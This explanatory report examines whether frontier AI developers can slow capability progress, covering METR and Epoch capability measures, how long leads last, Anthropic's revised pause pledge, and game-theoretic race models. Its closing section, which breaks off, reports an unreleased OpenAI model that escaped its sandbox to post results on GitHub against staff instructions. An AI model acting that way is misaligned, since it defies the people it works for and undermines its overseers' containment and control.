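# Whether frontier AI developers can set their own pace, and why regulators struggle to keep up

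## What setting the pace means, and how long a lead lasts

Frontier developers are the very few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Between March 2023 and June 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set a record on the capabilities index maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute. By choosing what to train and when, these companies largely determine the pace of AI, which is how quickly the best existing models become more capable. Pace is different from the frequency of product launches. A company can release a new version every month with little improvement, or release nothing for half a year while its unreleased models get much better.

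*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that developers slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He added that pacing does not mean halting training. How much a company would achieve by slowing down alone depends on which part of its work it slows and how far ahead of the others it is.

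### From pretraining to release

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a mass of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. This occupies a large share of the developer's chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once the model is useful, the developer's staff start working with it. This internal deployment can begin well before the public sees the model. Finally, the developer releases the model, sometimes to a restricted group of customers first.

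A developer can slow any of these stages, with very different effects. Postponing a pretraining run or pausing RL delays the next model by the same amount of time. Limiting internal deployment delays it indirectly, because researchers lose a tool that would have helped them build it faster. A waiting period, a set time during which a new model may not help to improve its successor, works this way. Holding back a release means the company forgoes revenue and the public waits, but it doesn't delay the next model in either of these ways, because the current one can still help with research inside the company.

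The clearest example is Anthropic in the second half of 2026. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models whose training runs had ended in July, in August–September and in September–October. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any model the public had seen. Staff who used the most capable one put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what they had reported for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Those figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they are rough impressions rather than measurements, but none of this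 required Anthropic to release a product.

OpenAI's researchers also work with agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

### Two measures of the pace

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR contracts skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. From the results METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human's working time:

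$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

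The horizon has grown exponentially, and faster lately. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks. Based on those estimates, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. There is no obvious sign of that slowdown so far. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months and describes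 some capabilities as still growing exponentially.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing has held up better under rechecking than its estimates of individual horizons. METR treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 turned out to be much easier than going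 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was using at that time.

A more basic complaint is that METR's tasks are too clean. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work, and slower growth. He seems to be right about the length of the horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below 16 hours. The same data give less support to his claim about growth. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At that low reliability, the horizon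 more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of slow growth concerns 80% reliability, so both findings can be true, and his matters more to a manager who needs work done without supervision.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the same quantity differently. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on at least four of more than three dozen tests into a single number. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130, GPT-5 at 150, and other models placed relative to them. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of those models and with developers'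 growing emphasis on RL.

Public scores can miss a change of pace, however, because they mostly cover released models. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on Epoch's index rose from 150.0 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year, in line with the earlier trend. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and included the company's unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that on public models alone one could argue that scores jumped once but otherwise kept rising at the same rate.

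The 1.9 multiple warrants some caution because it covers only one company and well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the wider conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the multiple falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

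### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, adds that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is the wrong measure of a developer's lead because it counts models, and developers often beat their own records. OpenAI held the top from April to November 2025 with four models in succession. For the question of slowing down, a lead is the time a rival would need, at its present speed, to reach what the leading developer has now. A rough estimate, using Epoch's dated scores, is the number of days between the release of each record-setting model and the release of the first model from a different company that scored at least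 as high.

| Record-setting model | Developer | Released | ECI | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
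| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

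The median time to a match is about 103 days, twice the median stay at the top. Individual rows are uncertain because Epoch's 90% intervals for the 2026 record-setters are mostly five or six points wide, and small score differences can change the count substantially. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, but the table lists 216 days before o3 was matched. Release dates also don't show what each company had in the laboratory. A rival may have caught up privately months earlier, or the leader may have had a better model it hadn't released. One to four months is therefore a reasonable working guess for a lead in 2026, but a developer's true lead could fall outside that range without outsiders knowing.

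Developers further back are still fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

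### The limit on slowing alone

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival, stops all work on capabilities for *d* months, and the rival carries on at its usual speed, which is also the speed at which the leader was moving. The best model in the world then stays where it is until one of two things happens. Either the leader starts again, after *d* months, or the rival draws level, after *L* months, and begins to push the frontier forward itself. Whichever comes first ends the standstill, so

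$$\text{delay to the frontier} = \min(d, L)$$

If a developer with a two-month lead pauses for six months, the frontier stops advancing for two months, until the nearest rival catches up and moves ahead. Each later capability arrives two months late, and the former leader resumes work four months behind that rival. The two-month limit also applies to a partial slowdown. If the leader works at half speed for six months, it loses three months of progress, but the frontier is delayed by only two.

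At 14 index points a year, a two-month lead amounts to about 2.3 points, less than the uncertainty on a single model's score. Amodei writes that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used it for safety work. No lead in the table is close to that long, which helps explain why two of his three proposed steps are coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between governments.

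The assumption that rivals keep their usual speed is the weak point of the formula. Let *k* be the rivals' speed during the pause as a multiple of their normal speed. When the pause ends they have made *kd* months of progress from a starting point *L* months back, while the frontier would otherwise have advanced by *d*. The delay becomes

$$\min\bigl(d,\; L + (1-k)\,d\bigr)$$

With the same two-month lead and six-month pause, the frontier loses five months instead of two if rivals had depended on the leader for ideas and drop to half speed without it. If they see an opportunity and work a quarter faster, it loses only half a month. If they work at one and a half times their normal speed, the pause brings the frontier forward by a month.

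There are reasons to expect some of both. Anthropic acts as though rivals learn from a leader. It described its redactions to METR's report as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap. In the other direction, a pause leaves the leader's customers and investors looking for alternatives, and a rival with more money can buy more chips. Any value of *k* for a real pause is a guess. It probably also depends on the length of the pause, since a rival can use the leader's published ideas for a while but cannot build a new data centre in six weeks.

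Leads may also become longer. If a developer's internal models speed up its own research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs, its lead grows even if public rankings don't change. A company moving at twice its rivals' speed gains a month of lead every month. This would give it much more room to slow down alone than any row of the table suggests, but only while its methods stay secret and its rivals don't find the same speed-up themselves.

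A delay of a few months is also very short by the standards of lawmaking. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert called the pacing problem in a volume they edited in 2011, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant blamed legal frameworks that assume a static technology, and legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adapt. Legislating earlier runs into a second difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei's account of the first calls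 for a pause, in 2023, closely fits the early half of the dilemma. He writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

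## The pause pledge Anthropic withdrew, and how other voluntary promises were kept

A law that takes years to pass can't deliver a delay of a few months, so for now such delays depend mostly on what developers promise and whether they keep their word. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) made an unusually explicit promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay a release whenever its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published account of which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, but withdrew it in February 2026.

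### How the promise changed

Anthropic loosely modelled the 2023 policy on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. It could release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

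The pause depended on tests that Anthropic promised to run every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning roughly sixfold growth in effective compute before the danger threshold, so that a model could not cross it between tests. If a test gave that warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

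The pledge made almost no allowance for rivals' behaviour. Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models. It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic could loosen the pledge only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

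By its own account, Anthropic kept the testing promises fairly well in the first year. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

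Anthropic widened the exception for rivals in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised to pause training if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard before the standard was in place. But it kept the exception in a footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic also removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the month it released that version.

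Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and reversed the default. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list on its own. A duty to delay remains in an appendix about competitors, and it applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It must also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

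| Version | If safeguards fall short | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Pause training until the security standard is in place | May lower safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and pressing for regulation |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Must delay only with a significant lead, or to match careful rivals | May continue, but must publish its reasoning and get board approval |
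| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival was reckless, whereas version 3.0 requires it to stop only if it has clear evidence that it has no close rival. That evidence will be hard to get, because Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "significant", the leads in Epoch AI's data run from about one to four months, and outsiders can't see what rivals have in their laboratories. If the condition is met, the duty lasts only as long as the lead, which Anthropic has promised to use for safety.

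Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In version 3.1, from April, it said that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit and always had been. The more substantial changes concern what counts as "highly capable". In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is plausibly the cause and more acceleration is likely to follow. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed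 if AI tools sped up research enormously but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress were drying up.

METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's scores puts Anthropic close to that threshold, but the margin of error includes values clearly below and clearly above it. METR's measure also isn't identical to the policy's, and the policy's test depends on what caused the speed-up as well as its size. Whether the duty to delay applies at all could therefore depend on Anthropic's own judgement.

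### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial left the question open, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Second, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for the most capable models were probably beyond any single company. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

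In the policy itself Anthropic leans on a collective action problem, which the research institute GovAI also identifies as the main justification in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. Society should care about the total risk from all developers, rather than the risk from each one.
2. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
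3. A developer that has fallen behind can no longer do the safety research, or the public good, that it could do at the front.
4. These losses outweigh the risk that the developer avoids by not building its own next model.

These premises imply that pausing alone can make the world less safe, so a developer should not promise to do it unconditionally. The argument depends on the fourth premise, which Anthropic doesn't state.

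The second premise holds only if the pause lasts longer than the developer's lead. Anthropic credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, so it's not obvious that the world becomes much less safe if one of them takes the lead. The careless rival in the argument would have to be a company further behind, which would need a longer pause to catch up.

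Anthropic's chief executive has also weakened the third premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company pulls others along because recruits, customers and the press reward good practices. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Nobody has a good estimate of how much influence a company loses by falling from first place to second. Anthropic wrote in both February and July that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

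### A race in numbers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) built a small model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

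Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays as soon as *s* is larger than Δ/*e*, so the safest the leader can be without losing the race is

$$s^* = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

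With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, this comes to 0.5. The table shows what happens if the leader instead commits in advance to a higher level, as Anthropic did in 2023, and the rival responds in its own interest.

| Leader's safety level | Rival's best response | Winner | Chance of a safe outcome | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays behind | Leader | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
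| 0.7 | Overtakes at 0.4 | Rival | 40% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | Overtakes at 0.7 | Rival | 70% | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The middle row illustrates Anthropic's argument. The leader insists on more caution than its lead allows, loses to a rival that cuts corners, and everyone ends up at greater risk. In the bottom row, the leader insists on complete safety and is so slow that the rival can win while being fairly careful itself, and the chance of a safe outcome rises to 70%. The leader still does worse than it would have by racing, which gives a company reason to avoid such a promise but doesn't give the public reason to want it gone.

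The bottom row holds only if the rival fears disaster as much as the leader does. If the rival doesn't believe in the danger and sets its safety level at zero whatever happens, the leader must stay below 0.3 to win, and a stricter promise leads to certain disaster. In that case Anthropic is right, and the leader can be cautious only up to the size of its lead. The argument therefore depends on whether the nearest rivals would use the extra time to be careful. The model has a single winner and a single chance of disaster, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts.

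Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it rises as teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to sacrifice to win. This finding is awkward for a policy in which the duty to stop depends on clear evidence about rivals' next models.

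Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) asked when a company would do better by being careful, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will reciprocate, a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain from exploiting careful rivals, and a bad result when nobody is careful. If *p* is the chance that the rival reciprocates, caution pays when

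$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

where *a* is the payoff when both are careful, *b* when a company is careful alone, *c* when it exploits a careful rival, and *d* when both race. Suppose these are worth 8, 0, 6 and 2. Caution then pays if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to reciprocate. If a fine or a loss of customers lowers the gain from exploiting a careful rival from 6 to 4, a 33% chance is enough. But if exploiting a careful rival were worth 9, and the other payoffs stayed the same, no amount of trust would make caution pay, and only a change in the payoffs could help.

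On this view, a company that wants to slow down should change incentives and build trust through shared research, outside oversight and rewards for high standards. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits this approach well because it gives rivals more confidence that Anthropic will be careful if they are. They would have more confidence still if they could check that Anthropic was keeping the promise. Plans for developers to slow down together are meant to provide that assurance.

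### A promise that lapses under competition

Critics of a promise to pause only while holding a clear lead can argue that it binds a company only when the company has little reason to break it. In their view, companies cut corners on safety mainly because rivals are close behind them. The promise lapses in that situation, when stopping would put the company at a serious disadvantage, and applies only when there is no close rival and the company would lose little by stopping.

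This is a good point about incentives, but it leaves out what a pause can achieve. A developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier by roughly its lead over competitors at most, so Anthropic's promise applies in the cases where keeping it would do some good. A leading company can still be tempted not to pause, since it can earn more by releasing early or use its best model to widen its lead.

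The timing of the rewrite is harder to defend. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied security against state-backed attackers at that point, and he sees no plausible way to achieve it in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was becoming likely to constrain the company, but before it did. The company's announcement also says that it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

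Karnofsky doesn't think the old promise was worth keeping, because a long pause by Anthropic alone, while the evidence of danger was still unclear, would look like crying wolf. He also says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR develop the idea for these policies in 2023. The policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and spread knowledge about the risks. None of that requires an unbreakable promise, because the embarrassment of falling short of its own published standard is enough to motivate a company.

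There is some evidence for this. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. That work took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the published standard gave them a common goal. The effect had faded by the next level because staff could see no way to meet its goals. But missing a standard is embarrassing only if outsiders believe the company can't lower it whenever it gets hard to meet.

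Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic's policy always included wording about a possible retreat if other developers didn't make similar commitments. This is accurate from version 2.0 onwards but generous to the original. METR's 2023 proposal did suggest an escape clause for careful developers facing reckless rivals, but Anthropic's first policy contained only the emergency exception and expressly ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself, and says Anthropic is responsible for that.

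Anthropic blames a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, the mutual assurances that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend may not help much, and the promise to match careful competitors is less useful than it looks.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise mostly with disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals are creating the danger anyway, it must explain its comparison with them and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out, or why he would then act on it.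 Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 does suggest that the company will sometimes hold back when it has a choice.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve for themselves

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on its rivals' behaviour. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

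Google DeepMind set fewer conditions. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection, and that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not specify what event would trigger a change, and it did not promise to announce one or to maintain any minimum level of protection.

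OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these, but its requirement to stay safer than the least careful rival is a relative standard. If that rival drops its safeguards, every company with such a clause may weaken its own. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company can truthfully say that its own reduction adds little to a danger that already exists, even though the reductions add up. In 2023, Anthropic gave this cumulative effect as its reason for ignoring rivals' models. From October 2024, it used the opposite reasoning to justify its exception, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

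By April 2025, all three companies that have recently led the field had reserved the right in their frameworks to depart from their commitments if others were less careful. Competitors therefore could not count on any of the three to stop alone.

### Promises to governments

A government can complain if a company breaks a promise made to it. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, publishing what their models can do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. None of the eight limited how fast a company could develop AI.

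*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

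Companies that scored zero may still have guarded their weights well, and they have some reason to keep quiet about their security. But because they published no evidence that they had kept this public commitment, neither customers nor the government could tell whether they had. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

The commitments developers made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came much closer to a pause. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading developers had now made a short version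 of Anthropic's 2023 promise, although each company chose its own thresholds.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published frameworks, some of them late. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and its final version in August. Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied breaking them.

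*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate or to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

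This standard is tougher than the text the companies signed, and it measures documents rather than conduct, so a company could score badly and still behave carefully. However, the missing pause thresholds bear directly on the Seoul commitments. Until a company says what level of risk is intolerable, its promise to stop at that level means little, and nobody can show that the company has broken it.

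Anthropic's rewrite raises the same problem. In May 2025 the company said its policy helped it satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Under version 3.0, it may continue development even when it judges the absolute risk from AI systems like its own to be high, provided it explains why its own contribution is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold, unless the threshold takes account of what rivals are doing.

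Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic meets this requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework. To thezvi, this shows that a company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important risks.

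The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways to check a company's work, and they slow it down only if the people doing the checking can stop something. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

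Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the Accord. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The 2023 commitments had no official with a staff to oversee them. But the Accord has no legal force, so Clayton would have to rely on publicity and whatever other influence the White House has over the companies.

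Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic had committed earlier in September to using them, and OpenAI followed. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators, but thezvi reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

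## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work on its most capable models four times in 2026, although no law required it to and no rival had promised to do the same. Three of the decisions followed incidents in which its models got past restrictions meant to contain them, and the fourth followed poor results in the company's own tests. None of the four decisions stopped all of the company's work.

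### An early warning and the attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

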